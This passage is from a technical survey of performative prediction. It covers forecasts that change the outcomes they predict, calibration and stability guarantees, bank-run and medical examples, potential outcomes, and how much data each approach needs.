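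Adding the test c = p changes this behavior. Let A be the total of y − p and B the total of p · (y − p), so that S(p) = A + Bp. The table shows one possible sequence of outcomes.

| Round | A | B | S(p) | Forecast | Event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 − p | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −p | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 − p | 1 | No |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | −2p | 0 | Yes |
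| 6 | 1 | −2 | 1 − 2p | ½ | |

By the sixth round, the event has happened after all three forecasts of 0 and after neither forecast of 1, so the algorithm moves to a forecast of 50%.

In the exam example, these two tests are enough to force the forecast to match the outcome it causes. The average of y − p is 0.2 minus half the average forecast, so it is zero only if the average forecast is 0.4. The average of p · (y − p) is then zero only if the average of p² is 0.16, which is the square of 0.4. A quantity doesn't vary if its average square equals the square of its average, so every forecast must be 0.4, the fixed point. The forecaster reaches it without knowing the formula for the response.

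Perdomo and Recht give a more extreme example of how weak a single test can be. Suppose a forecaster must name a number each day so that the outcome falls below it on 90% of days. The forecaster can do this without looking at any outcomes by naming an impossibly high number on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth. They conclude that forecasts are useful only if they do well against a meaningful baseline. The choice of tests therefore matters as much here as in ordinary outcome indistinguishability.

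### Why calibrated forecasts are stable

With suitable tests, performative multicalibration also gives a guarantee about the loss. Perdomo proves this for yes-or-no outcomes, squared loss and any class of rival rules h. If f is performatively multicalibrated with error ε for the test p − ½ and for the test h(x) − ½ for every rival h, then f is performatively stable up to a small multiple of ε, meaning that no rival's loss on the outcomes f causes is lower than f's by more than that amount.

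The proof adapts the argument for Loss OI, with modeled outcomes drawn from the published probabilities. No rival has a lower loss than f on those outcomes, and the tests ensure that each loss is about the same on real outcomes.

For squared loss, one can also see the result directly from the identity

(h − y)² − (p − y)² = (h − p)² − 2(h − p)(y − p).

The left side is the amount by which the rival's loss exceeds that of the published forecast. The first term on the right is never negative. In the second, h − p is the difference between the two kinds of test, so the average of (h − p)(y − p) is at most 2ε in size. The rival's average loss can therefore be lower by at most 4ε. (Perdomo gives the margin as 2ε because his version of the loss is half as large.)

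This improves considerably on the earlier theory of stability, which guarantees that repeated retraining reaches a stable model only if the data respond weakly and smoothly to the model. That condition excludes any response with a cutoff. Perdomo's predictor is stable however people respond, as long as their features stay the same, but it may be randomized and may lie outside the class of models it is compared with.

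*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) also removes the restriction on features. Its result applies to any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose total loss exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If a bank deploys the models that such an algorithm produces and then chooses among them at random, the mixture is performatively stable, even if applicants change their features in response. Ordinary gradient descent is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is convex. The result concerns only the loss, so it doesn't by itself ensure that forecasts are right within particular groups.

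### Matching the response map or matching at the forecast

Both indistinguishability approaches compare modeled outcomes with real ones, but in different situations. Kim and Perdomo's model must be accurate about what would happen under every rule in the comparison class, including rules that nobody has adopted. A performatively multicalibrated predictor has to be accurate only about the outcomes that follow the forecasts it publishes.

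| | Performative omnipredictor | Performatively multicalibrated predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What it produces | A probability for each available decision | One published forecast |
| Which outcomes must match | Those under every rival rule and every recommended rule | Those that follow the published forecasts |
| Outcomes used to judge a rival | Those the rival would cause | Those the published forecasts cause |
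| Guarantee | Performative optimality | Performative stability |

The exam example shows why a forecast that matches the outcome it causes is not guaranteed to be the best one to publish. Suppose a school publishes 40% and 40% of its students pass. This would happen if the pass rate were 0.2 + 0.5p, or if it were 40% whatever the school published. Publishing 100% would raise the pass rate to 70% in the first case and change nothing in the second. The forecast of 40% passes every test in both cases and leads to the same records, so the school cannot tell from them whether another forecast would lead to a better result.

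Perdomo describes stability rather than optimality as the natural limit of using online calibration algorithms when forecasts affect outcomes. This weaker guarantee is easier to obtain in one respect, because the online algorithm learns from the results of its own forecasts. Kim and Perdomo instead need data on decisions across their whole comparison class, which they get from a randomized experiment.

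### Forecasts that pass the tests and predict badly

A stable predictor may still have a high performative risk. To show how high, Perdomo constructs an example with no features, in which a forecast of p leads to an event with probability

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and g(p) = p − 0.01 if p > 0.5.

The event's probability follows the forecast almost exactly but always misses by one percentage point, so there is no fixed point. Now let the forecaster publish ½ half the time and ½ + α the rest of the time, where α is a small positive number. The event is one point more likely than a forecast of ½ and one point less likely than a forecast of ½ + α. For any test c, the average error is therefore

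0.005 · [c(½) − c(½ + α)].

If c is continuous, a small enough α makes this as small as desired. For the constant test, it is exactly zero.

Perdomo's theorem is correct if the forecaster knows the tests, or at least a limit on how steep they are, before choosing α. It is worded as though a single predictor could pass all bounded continuous tests with arbitrarily small error, but for any given α, some continuous test falls from 1 to −1 between ½ and ½ + α and has an error of 0.01.

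These forecasts have a squared loss of about 0.25, because they are always close to one half and the outcome is either 0 or 1. They explain essentially none of the variation in the outcome. A forecast of 0 would make the event happen only 1% of the time, for a loss of 0.01, and a forecast of 1 would have the same loss.

Perdomo also claims that forecasts near one half have the highest performative risk possible in this example. This is very nearly true. For p up to 0.5, the expected squared loss works out as

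0.01 + 0.98p − p²,

which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but reaches its maximum of 0.2501 at p = 0.49. By symmetry, 0.51 gives the same maximum. The difference of 0.0001 contradicts the exact statement of the theorem, but it doesn't affect the conclusion that a predictor can pass demanding tests and have almost the worst possible loss.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must steer outcomes as well as match them. The example supports this only if the goal is low squared loss. Every forecast in it is wrong by exactly one percentage point, so forecasts of 0, 50% and 100% are equally accurate as probabilities. They differ only in how predictable they make the event, and squared loss does not measure whether anyone would want it to be more predictable.

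Stable forecasts can also have close to the lowest possible loss. Farina and Perdomo consider an outcome that is 1 if the forecast is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. A forecaster who retrains only on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever and is wrong every time. A forecaster who publishes the average of all past outcomes soon alternates between one half and slightly more than one half. A random choice among these forecasts is close to stable, and its loss approaches 0.25, the lowest possible here. Farina and Perdomo list as an open problem how outcomes must respond to forecasts for stable forecasts to be optimal as well.

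### Why the predictor must randomize

In the examples with a jump, no single forecast is right even on average, so the forecaster has to mix at least two. For g(p), mixing corrects an error of only one percentage point. The error is much larger in the intensive care example because a forecast of 70.1% triggers the extra care and a forecast of 70% doesn't. If the unit publishes 70% for five patients in seven and 70.1% for the other two, chosen at random, overall mortality is exactly 70%.

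Averaging the forecasts would not work. The average is slightly above 70%, so every patient would get the extra care and only 20% would die. This is why the online-to-batch method picks one of the saved rules instead of averaging their forecasts.

Randomization can also help when the response is continuous. A single stable model then exists under standard assumptions about the loss, but it may be impractical to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the response is even slightly stronger than retraining can handle, finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Using a stable mixture of models avoids this difficulty.

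If the response to forecasts is weak enough, the forecaster can use a single model instead of choosing one at random from a mixture. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that, under roughly the conditions that make retraining converge, averaging the parameters of the models in a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture gives a stable model. This works even at the threshold εβ/γ = 1, where retraining can fail.

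Randomization does not make each forecast value accurate on its own. In the intensive care example, 90% of patients with a forecast of 70% die, but only 20% of those with a forecast of 70.1% do. The mixture passes tests that treat the two forecasts almost alike, but a test that separates them would find errors of 20 and about 50 percentage points.

Ordinary calibration theory handles tests with jumps by rounding forecasts at random. For example, a forecaster might turn 89% into 90% four times in five and into 85% otherwise. The chance of publishing any particular value then varies smoothly with the original forecast, so K29 can be used for the smoothed tests. Perdomo and Recht prove that this gives nearly calibrated forecasts, but their proof assumes that the rounding doesn't affect the outcomes, so it doesn't apply if people react to the rounded number. In the intensive care example, no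 method could work because no forecast is a fixed point.

The need for continuous tests is therefore a limitation where people use cutoffs. The doctors in this example care only whether a forecast is above 70%, which is a discontinuous test, so the guarantee does not cover it.

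## Whether the guarantees reward self-fulfilling forecasts

Neither version of outcome indistinguishability scores a predictor on how small its errors are, which gives some reason to hope that neither would favor a forecast that comes true by ruining a bank. But much depends on who chooses among the forecasts that pass the tests, and on what grounds.

### A regulator with three possible forecasts

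In a hypothetical example, a regulator must publish a probability of 0.05, 0.2 or 0.9 that a bank will fail. Depositors read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money, so the true probability of failure depends on the forecast.

| Published forecast | Probability of failure after publication | Expected squared loss | Forecast matches outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1375 | No |
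| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Yes |

A regulator who minimizes squared loss publishes 0.9 and ruins the bank, for the same reason that squared loss favored announcing a run in the newspaper example. The forecast of 0.2 is equally well calibrated and far better for the bank, but it has the highest loss of the three. Even the false forecast of 0.05 has a lower loss, because it calms depositors, which makes the outcome more predictable.

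Performative multicalibration rules out 0.05. Suppose the regulator deals with many such banks and publishes 0.05 for a share w of them. The average of y − p is then 0.1w, because forecasts of 0.2 and 0.9 have zero average error and cannot offset the error at 0.05. So even the constant test limits w to 10ε. But 0.2 and 0.9 both pass every test, as does any mixture of the two, so calibration gives no reason to prefer either.

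Now suppose the regulator has an accurate model of the response, which is what a performative omnipredictor tries to approximate. The model gives failure probabilities of 0.15, 0.2 and 0.9, and the regulator has to supply a loss. If the regulator minimizes squared loss, it again announces 0.9. If it minimizes a loss of 1 for a failure and 0 for a survival, it announces 0.05, which is misleading because the bank then fails with probability 0.15. Neither loss leads the regulator to announce 0.2.

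### Putting a price on failure

One might expect a compromise between these two losses to lead to the forecast in the middle. Let the loss be the squared loss plus λ if the bank fails, where λ is the price of a failure. The expected losses are:

- 0.1375 + 0.15λ for a forecast of 0.05
- 0.16 + 0.2λ for a forecast of 0.2
- 0.09 + 0.9λ for a forecast of 0.9

The best forecast is 0.9 when λ is below 0.0475/0.75, or about 0.063, and 0.05 when λ is higher. The forecast of 0.2 is never best, because 0.05 has both a lower squared loss and a lower chance of failure. The regulator chooses 0.2 only if it first excludes forecasts that would be false and then gives failure enough weight. The exclusion leaves only 0.2 and 0.9, and 0.2 is better when λ is above 0.07/0.7 = 0.1.

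These thresholds are low. A completely wrong forecast has a loss of 1, so a regulator who considers a bank failure more than a tenth as bad will avoid forecasting 0.9. With other numbers the threshold could be much higher, and data about banks cannot determine what λ should be.

With a response model, the regulator can exclude false forecasts by comparing each forecast with the failure probability that the model gives for it. The comparison is reliable here if the comparison class contains the three rules that each publish one forecast for all banks and the collection of losses contains the loss for failure, because performative OI then puts each modeled probability within ε of the true one. With many kinds of bank, the model only has to be right on average, so a forecast that matches the model for a particular bank could still be wrong.

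Avoiding a reward for a bad fixed point, ruling that point out, and ensuring honest reports are therefore three different properties. Calibration requires honest reports and gives no reward for publishing 0.9, but it doesn't rule 0.9 out. A response model combined with the loss for failure does rule it out, but sacrifices honesty. Squared loss rewards the bad fixed point and doesn't ensure honesty in general, although the best report is honest here. The exponential scoring rule of Oesterheld and colleagues makes reports nearly honest but still favors either the highest or the lowest fixed point.

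The earlier defense of loss minimization, that the designer chose the wrong loss, is less convincing here because every value of λ leads to either the harmful forecast or the false one. Adding a concern for the bank is not enough without separately requiring honesty.

Someone who favors calibration can answer that a forecaster's job is to be right, and that choosing between a healthy bank and a failed one is a political matter. This division of labor is sensible if somebody else makes the choice. With calibration alone, nobody makes it, and whether the bank fails depends on details of the algorithm. Perdomo accepts that calibration alone is not enough.

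The example somewhat supports Kim and Perdomo's view that the user should choose the loss. A user who asks for accuracy can see a 90% chance of failure next to the recommended forecast and can change the loss before publishing. A predictor trained directly on squared loss would give only the forecast.

### Where an incentive could enter during training

So far, the regulator has chosen its forecast knowingly. It would be more troubling if training produced a predictor that steers outcomes when nobody intended it to. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behavior would improve measured performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner would adopt that behavior given enough capacity and experience, and hidden if it would not. Measuring performance by squared loss in use creates an incentive to publish 0.9, but the training procedure determines whether that incentive stays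 hidden.

Their experiments with an outer loop showed that selecting among learners can reveal such an incentive, but another of their tests shows that an outer loop isn't always necessary. In that test, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by ½ and raises its next reward by 1, but the designers set it to maximize only the current reward, so it should never cooperate. A simple version of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward of each action, nevertheless cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the learner usually repeats its last move, it tends to cooperate when its earlier cooperation has raised the reward, and it attributes the increase to its current move.

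The comparison below of the procedures behind the two guarantees is inferred from how the algorithms work. Neither Kim and Perdomo's paper nor Perdomo's proves it.

POI-Boost learns from an experiment that assigns decisions at random, so its model cannot alter its own training data. If the model exaggerated the chance of failure after a forecast of 0.2, its predictions would not match the records of banks that received that forecast, and a suitable audit would correct it. Training therefore does not reward influencing banks. Forecasts are chosen for their influence only later, when a user supplies a loss, and they then steer banks toward the outcomes that loss favors.

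This protection lasts only as long as the data come from the experiment. Suppose the regulator keeps updating the model from its own published forecasts and always publishes 0.05. The new records contain no banks that received 0.2 or 0.9, so they cannot correct a mistake about either. If the model exaggerated the risk for banks that receive 0.2, the error would persist, like the false claim in Hudson's example that extra care is deadly. Still, nothing in the algorithm pushes the model toward such a mistake.

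Online calibration alters its own data, since people react to each forecast before the algorithm learns from the result. But K29 makes corrections based on totals of the signed errors y − p, weighted by the tests. After a forecast of 0.2 or 0.9, the expected change in every total is zero, so the algorithm corrects neither. It never calculates squared loss, so the lower loss at 0.9 does not make it favor that forecast.

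But K29 can still settle on a bad fixed point, even without a reward for doing so. Suppose a forecast of 1 always causes a run that closes the bank. K29's totals all start at zero, and when they are all zero it publishes 1. The bank fails, so the error is zero, the totals don't change, and K29 publishes 1 for the next bank too. This repeats for every later bank, and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. K29 starts with 1 because of an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. If it checked S(0) before S(1), it would start with 0, and if that forecast always kept the bank open, it would keep publishing 0.

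K29 might also tend slightly to stay where outcomes are more predictable. Its totals fluctuate even when the forecast is right, because each outcome is either 0 or 1. The variance of a single error is 0.16 at the forecast of 0.2 and 0.09 at 0.9. The larger fluctuations at 0.2, the less predictable fixed point, could move the algorithm away from it more often. This is speculative, and the size of any effect would depend on the tests and on how people respond to forecasts between 0.2 and 0.9.

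The incentive returns once somebody chooses among calibrated models by their accuracy in use. Suppose an agency trains several forecasters, some of which settle at 0.2 and others at 0.9, and keeps those with the lowest squared loss. All of them are calibrated, but those at 0.9 have the lower loss, so the agency keeps the forecasters that ruin banks, although nobody trained any of them to steer outcomes. The agency acts as the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The ordinary practice of testing two versions of a product and keeping the more accurate one has the same structure. In the simulated recommender, the outer loop caused extra drift only among learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that stronger predictors may be more prone to the problem.

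Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through several copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's influence goes to whichever learner arrives next. In their two simple tests, this mostly reduced the unwanted behavior to about the level seen without an outer loop, but cooperation remained as high as 20% in a population of ten learners with selection after every step. The method didn't work well in the simulated recommender.

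For published forecasts there may be a more direct remedy. The agency could publish each model's forecast for half of the banks, chosen at random, but score both models on every bank:

| | Loss of the 0.2 model | Loss of the 0.9 model |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that received 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Banks that received 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| All banks | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The models tie, so making failure more predictable no longer gives an advantage. In the same kind of trial, a model that publishes 0.2 beats one that falsely publishes 0.05, by 0.145 to 0.16. The principle resembles Hudson's competitive scoring, in which gains from predictability cancel because every predictor shares them. It removes the reward for ruining banks, but the agency still has to choose between 0.2 and 0.9 on other grounds.

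### Accurate medical models that do harm

In medicine, the choice of which models to keep often depends on measured accuracy. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, reports that self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation decisions have affected patients' survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues ask whether the usual checks on a deployed model would reveal such harm.

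Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a deliberately simple setting with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumor grows fast. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or nobody. After deployment, they treat patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Accuracy is measured by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC doesn't fall after deployment. This is looser than the usual meaning, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients and not on whether its probabilities are right.

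A harmful model can pass this check, as in the radiotherapy example with made-up numbers. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumors, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. A model fitted to past records, when everyone received treatment, predicts 60% survival for the first group and 40% for the second. The hospital then treats only patients with a prediction above 50%. Survival falls from 40% to 20% among patients with fast-growing tumors, and from 50% to 40% overall, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

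Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in this setting the AUC cannot fall if the treatment never lowers the probability of the predicted outcome, whether the model initially ranked patients well or badly. In simulations with a range of plausible values, they found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even without a large difference in the treatment's effect between the two groups.

A falling AUC can be just as misleading. Suppose a clinic that used to treat nobody starts giving a drug to patients a model rates as high-risk, and their risk of a heart attack drops from 30% to 15%. Low-risk patients stay at 10%. If the groups are the same size, the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56, and the clinic might withdraw a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks. Interpreting the change requires knowing whether the outcome is good or bad and whether doctors used to treat everyone or nobody.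 A rise in the AUC indicates harm in two of the four combinations and benefit in the other two.

Calibration is more sensitive to such changes. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors when only 20% survive, so a calibration check would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was for the better. The heart attack model also becomes miscalibrated, because the drug prevents half of the heart attacks the model predicts in the high-risk group.

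The same reasoning explains why calibration both before and after deployment means that the model changed nothing. For each group of patients,

change in probability of the outcome = change in treatment × effect of treatment,

where the change in treatment is 1, 0 or −1. If the same forecasts fit both the old and the new outcomes, the left side is zero, so either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment has no effect on it. The proof relies on there being only two kinds of patient, who receive different forecasts. With more kinds, a change of treatment could help some patients and harm others who have the same forecast, and the model could remain calibrated. But the average outcome at each forecast would still be the same as before.

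Van Amsterdam and colleagues seem to go slightly too far in calling such a model useless for treatment decisions. If the hospital withheld radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumors, survival would not change and the model would stay calibrated, but half of the patients would avoid the side effects of a treatment that doesn't help them.

Performative multicalibration requires calibration only after publication, so the theorem is not an objection to it. But recalibrating the model can hide the harm. Suppose the hospital updates its model, which now predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors. The hospital continues to withhold treatment, 20% of these patients survive, and the model passes every calibration test on the resulting outcomes. Under the hospital's rule, 20% is the only calibrated forecast for these patients. A forecast above 50% would get them treated,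 but only 40% would then survive. To treat them and keep its forecasts calibrated, the hospital would have to change the rule.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring whether patients do better, whereas guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency at the time still focused on monitoring predictive performance. The best test is a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also suggest that researchers who want to improve treatment should predict outcomes under each treatment, instead of a single outcome that reflects past practice.

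### What "accurate" means when a forecast guides a decision

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, develop that suggestion into a criticism of both accuracy and steering as goals. They argue that performativity makes the word "accurate" ambiguous, because a forecast can be accurate on past records or accurate once people act on it. In one of their examples, pneumonia patients with asthma rarely die in a hospital's records because doctors send them straight to intensive care. A model that learns this pattern correctly will label them low risk. If doctors then admit only patients labeled high risk, those with asthma will go home and more of them will die.

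Zezulka and Genin trace the problem to the wording of ordinary forecasts. "High risk" can mean that a patient will do badly whatever the doctors do, or that the patient will do badly unless they intervene. One reading suggests giving up and the other suggests acting. Strictly speaking, a standard forecast supports neither, because it estimates the risk if doctors proceed as usual. Let Y¹ be the outcome with treatment and Y⁰ the outcome without it (the potential outcomes), and let D be 1 if the patient receives treatment and 0 if not. The forecast then estimates

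Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D),

which mixes the effect of the treatment with a guess about who will get it.

Zezulka and Genin reject the goal of publishing forecasts that come true, because it treats a self-defeating forecast as a problem but not a self-fulfilling one. They cite Perdomo's result as proof that forecasts meeting this goal can exist. For patients with asthma, a modeler with this goal would have to find a middling risk that leads doctors to give middling care. The forecast would be right, but the patients would do worse than they could have.

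They also reject forecasts chosen for their good effects. In a hypothetical case, modelers want more unemployed women to receive job training, so they adjust the women's risk scores to suit the habits of caseworkers in Graz. The caseworkers eventually notice, stop trusting the scores and compensate for the adjustment, which defeats its purpose. The regulator who publishes 0.05 runs the same risk. If depositors learn that the announced figure is a third of the true one, they may respond differently to the next announcement, making the response model out of date.

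Their alternative is to report Y⁰ and Y¹ separately. For fast-growing tumors, the hospital would see 20% survival without radiotherapy and 40% with it, and for slow-growing tumors 60% either way. It could then treat fewer patients by withholding radiotherapy from those with slow-growing tumors, and overall survival would stay at 50%. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention a similar remedy for loans, predicting default risk separately for each interest rate, but add that it doesn't help when applicants change their recorded features to get a better score.

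Separate figures for each potential outcome also help people who disagree about goals. Some caseworkers want to train the unemployed people with the worst prospects, and others want to train those who would gain the most. With both figures, they can see when the two aims favor the same person. In earlier work with Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin estimated that training those at highest risk would narrow the gender gap in re-employment without raising overall long-term unemployment, because training tended to help high-risk people more. They acknowledge that this pattern doesn't hold everywhere.

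This is close to Kim and Perdomo's position. Zezulka and Genin approve of performative omnipredictors because they see them as estimates of potential outcomes. Their objection to steering therefore applies to an omnipredictor only when the decision is a forecast meant to influence its readers. It does not apply, for example, to a school that assigns a tutor because tutoring raises the chance of graduation, since the school is steering openly and deceives nobody.

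A defender of Perdomo's approach can reply that many forecasts are not advice about a treatment. An election forecast, for example, reaches millions of voters, and no official chooses between two treatments for them. In such cases, reporting potential outcomes is not an obvious substitute for publishing one number that turns out to be right.

The alternative also assumes that reporting the potential outcomes doesn't change them. Doctors who read that a patient will do well in the hospital might become complacent and give worse care. Zezulka and Genin consider the assumption realistic if the people who make the decision don't carry out the treatment, and if the figures stay private or are shared carefully with patients. A regulator deciding whether to lend money to a troubled bank could meet these conditions by privately comparing the bank's chance of failure with and without the loan. But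 the regulator could not safely publish the bank's chance of failure under each of the three forecasts it could make, because that would be a fourth announcement with its own effect on depositors.

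## What the guarantees cost in data

Predicting the outcome under each possible decision requires records of people who received each decision. Existing records may lack these, because doctors and schools usually help the people who seem to need it. A performative omnipredictor therefore needs an experiment that assigns decisions at random, while performative multicalibration needs published forecasts that people react to. The two guarantees also require different amounts of data.

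### One experiment for every rule

Suppose a school district wants to know the performative risk of a rule h that gives each student one of N kinds of support. In the experiment Kim and Perdomo use, the district assigns each student one of the N decisions uniformly at random and records the features x, the decision ŷ and the outcome y.

For any student, the random decision agrees with the rule with probability 1/N. When it does, the outcome occurs with probability p*(x, h(x)), exactly as if the district had adopted the rule. Now count the loss for students whose decision agrees with the rule, and count zero for everyone else. On average this gives 1/N of the loss under the rule, so

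performative risk of h = N · average of ℓ(x, ŷ, y) · 1[ŷ = h(x)],

where the last factor is 1 if the decision agrees with the rule and 0 if it does not.

In the earlier tutoring example, suppose that 1,000 students receive group or individual tutoring at random. About 500 get the kind that suits them, and 200 of those don't graduate. Under the loss 1 − y, the estimated risk of giving everyone suitable tutoring is 2 · 200/1,000 = 0.4, which is correct. Of the other 500, 300 don't graduate, so giving everyone the unsuitable kind has a risk of 0.6. We can use the same records to evaluate giving everyone group tutoring. About 500 students received it and 250 of them didn't graduate, so the risk is 0.5.

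Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting, because each record that agrees with the rule has a weight of one divided by the probability (the propensity) of its decision. The method works even if the decisions aren't equally likely, as long as the experimenter knows their probabilities and none of them is zero. Very small probabilities make the estimates unreliable, because a decision with a probability of 1% has a weight of 100, so a few records can dominate the result.

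### How large the experiment must be

Any estimate from a sample is off by some amount. Let |H| be the number of rules in the comparison class, |L| the number of losses and δ the acceptable probability of failure. Kim and Perdomo prove that all the estimated risks are within ε of the true ones, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of people in the experiment is at least

2ℓmax²N² · ln(2|H||L|/δ)/ε².

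With three decisions, a million rules, ten losses between 0 and 1, an error of 0.05 and a 5% probability of failure, the logarithm is 19.8 and the bound is 2 · 9 · 19.8/0.0025, or about 143,000 people. Kim and Perdomo did not try to minimize this number. Their proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray by chance, and applying it directly gives about 36,000, a quarter as many.

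Deploying each rule in turn would take far more data. Estimating one average to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, which is 400 here, so a million rules would take hundreds of millions, even before limiting the probability of failure. If that probability is held to the same 5% across all rules and losses, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 4,000 people per rule, or four billion in total.

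The experiment needs far fewer records because each one counts toward every rule that gives the same decision. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of rules, so going from a million rules to a billion raises it from 143,000 records to about 192,000. The number of possible decisions matters more. Doubling it quadruples the bound, because fewer people receive the decision that any given rule would have chosen.

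### Checking the model's own recommendations

The figure of 143,000 covers only performative OI, the condition on rules in the comparison class. Those rules are fixed in advance, so one set of records is enough to test them however often the model changes.

The rules that the model recommends, however, change whenever POI-Boost corrects the model. They also depend on the records used for earlier corrections, so they may favor decisions that happened to do well in those records. Testing them on the same records could make them look better than they are. Kim and Perdomo avoid this by collecting new randomized data in every round. Each round takes on the order of N²/ε² samples when losses lie between 0 and 1, and there can be on the order of N/ε² rounds, so the total grows as N³/ε⁴.

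This term can account for most of the data needed. In the example, the tighter limit derived earlier is 300 corrections. Kim and Perdomo's formula, applied to the ten recommended rules with the 5% probability of failure divided among the rounds, requires about 84,000 people per round, or 25 million in all. The algorithm may stop much sooner, as it did after four corrections in the tutoring example, but the designer can't count on that.

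These numbers strengthen the earlier objection that a district could keep the experiment's records and search the comparison class directly. If every estimated risk is within ε of the truth, the rule with the lowest estimated risk is within 2ε of the best rule in the class. Kim and Perdomo prove the same margin for the omnipredictor, but 143,000 people are enough to achieve it by direct search. Under the known bounds, the convenience of an omnipredictor therefore requires much more data. Kim and Perdomo leave the exact sample requirement to future work.

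### Using records of past forecasts

Experiments on this scale are often impractical, so it would be useful to learn the response map from ordinary records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when this is possible in the same setting, where forecasts affect outcomes but not features.

The main difficulty is that most deployed models are deterministic, so people with the same features always receive the same forecast. Suppose a model always forecasts ŷ = x, and the average outcome is 0.5x. The forecast may have no effect, or the features may contribute 0.3x and the forecast 0.2ŷ. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, however many we collect under this model. But if someone with x = 1 received a forecast of 0 instead, the average outcome would be 0.5 under the first explanation and 0.3 under the second.

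Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions that can make the effect of a forecast identifiable:

- The forecasts contain some randomness, which a designer may have added for privacy or fairness.
- The deployed model is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. For example, if the features have a straight-line effect but the forecasts follow a curve, one can separate the two.
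- The forecasts take only a few values, while the direct effect of the features is continuous. Students just above and below the cutoff for a "high risk" label are nearly alike, so a jump in their outcomes at the cutoff suggests that the label had an effect.

The last two conditions depend on assumptions about how features affect outcomes. Comparing students near a cutoff gives direct evidence only about those students, so applying the result to others requires a further assumption.

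All three conditions require a record of the forecasts. Without this record, a model of the outcomes can fail as soon as a new forecasting model replaces the old one. If a forecast ŷ adds αŷ to the average outcome, the outcome model's squared loss rises by α² times the average squared difference between the old and new forecasts. With α = 0.5 and forecasts that differ by 0.2, the increase is 0.01.

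Later, *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) gave conditions for estimating how a digital platform's actions affect what its users consume, without assuming that the platform randomizes its actions. It models how consumption changes over time. Both results make ordinary records more useful, but identifying an effect is only the first step toward a performative omnipredictor, and Kim and Perdomo leave open how to train one from such records.

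### Learning by publishing

Performative multicalibration avoids the experiment, but the forecaster has to publish forecasts to real people while it is still learning. Perdomo proves that with k continuous tests and n published forecasts, the K29 algorithm gives a predictor whose error on every test is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√(k/n) + 4√((ln k + ln(1/δ))/n).

The first term comes from K29, and the second allows for chance differences between the people in the training rounds and the wider population. With 100 tests and δ = 0.05, the two terms are about 10/√n and 11/√n. Their sum falls to 0.05 when n is about 177,000.

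A school system that issued 60,000 forecasts a year would reach this number in about three years, while a pollster who published one a week would need about 3,400 years. K29 also uses the outcome of each forecast before making the next one, which is a serious limitation when the outcome is graduation several years later.

The number of forecasts needed depends heavily on the tests. With 10,000 tests instead of 100, the bound rises to about 5.2 million forecasts, because the first term grows with the square root of k. Tests with a simple structure can require far fewer. If the 100 tests are the forecast plus a weighted sum of the features (with limits on the size of both), the first term becomes √(2/n), and about 62,000 forecasts are enough. Perdomo's conversion also works with other online algorithms, so a better algorithm would lower the bound.

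No algorithm can improve on the 1/ε² rate in general. The guarantee has to hold even when forecasts have no effect on outcomes and the only test is whether they are right on average. The problem is then to estimate how often a biased coin comes up heads to within ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

### The newest rates when forecasts have no effect

Most research on sample sizes concerns static data, where forecasts don't influence outcomes and records are independent draws from one population. Several results from 2025 and 2026 have changed what theorists know about this case.

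*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about 1/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors, are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration if the number of groups can grow as the permitted error ε shrinks. Some recent algorithms had already reached 1/ε³, while other earlier ones needed between 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε¹⁰ by the same measure. In the paper's hardest case, there are roughly 1/ε kinds of people, and the groups are chosen so that the predictor must be nearly right about each kind. Estimating one probability to within ε takes about 1/ε² samples, so estimating all of them takes about 1/ε³. With a fixed number of groups, or for calibration alone, 1/ε² is enough.

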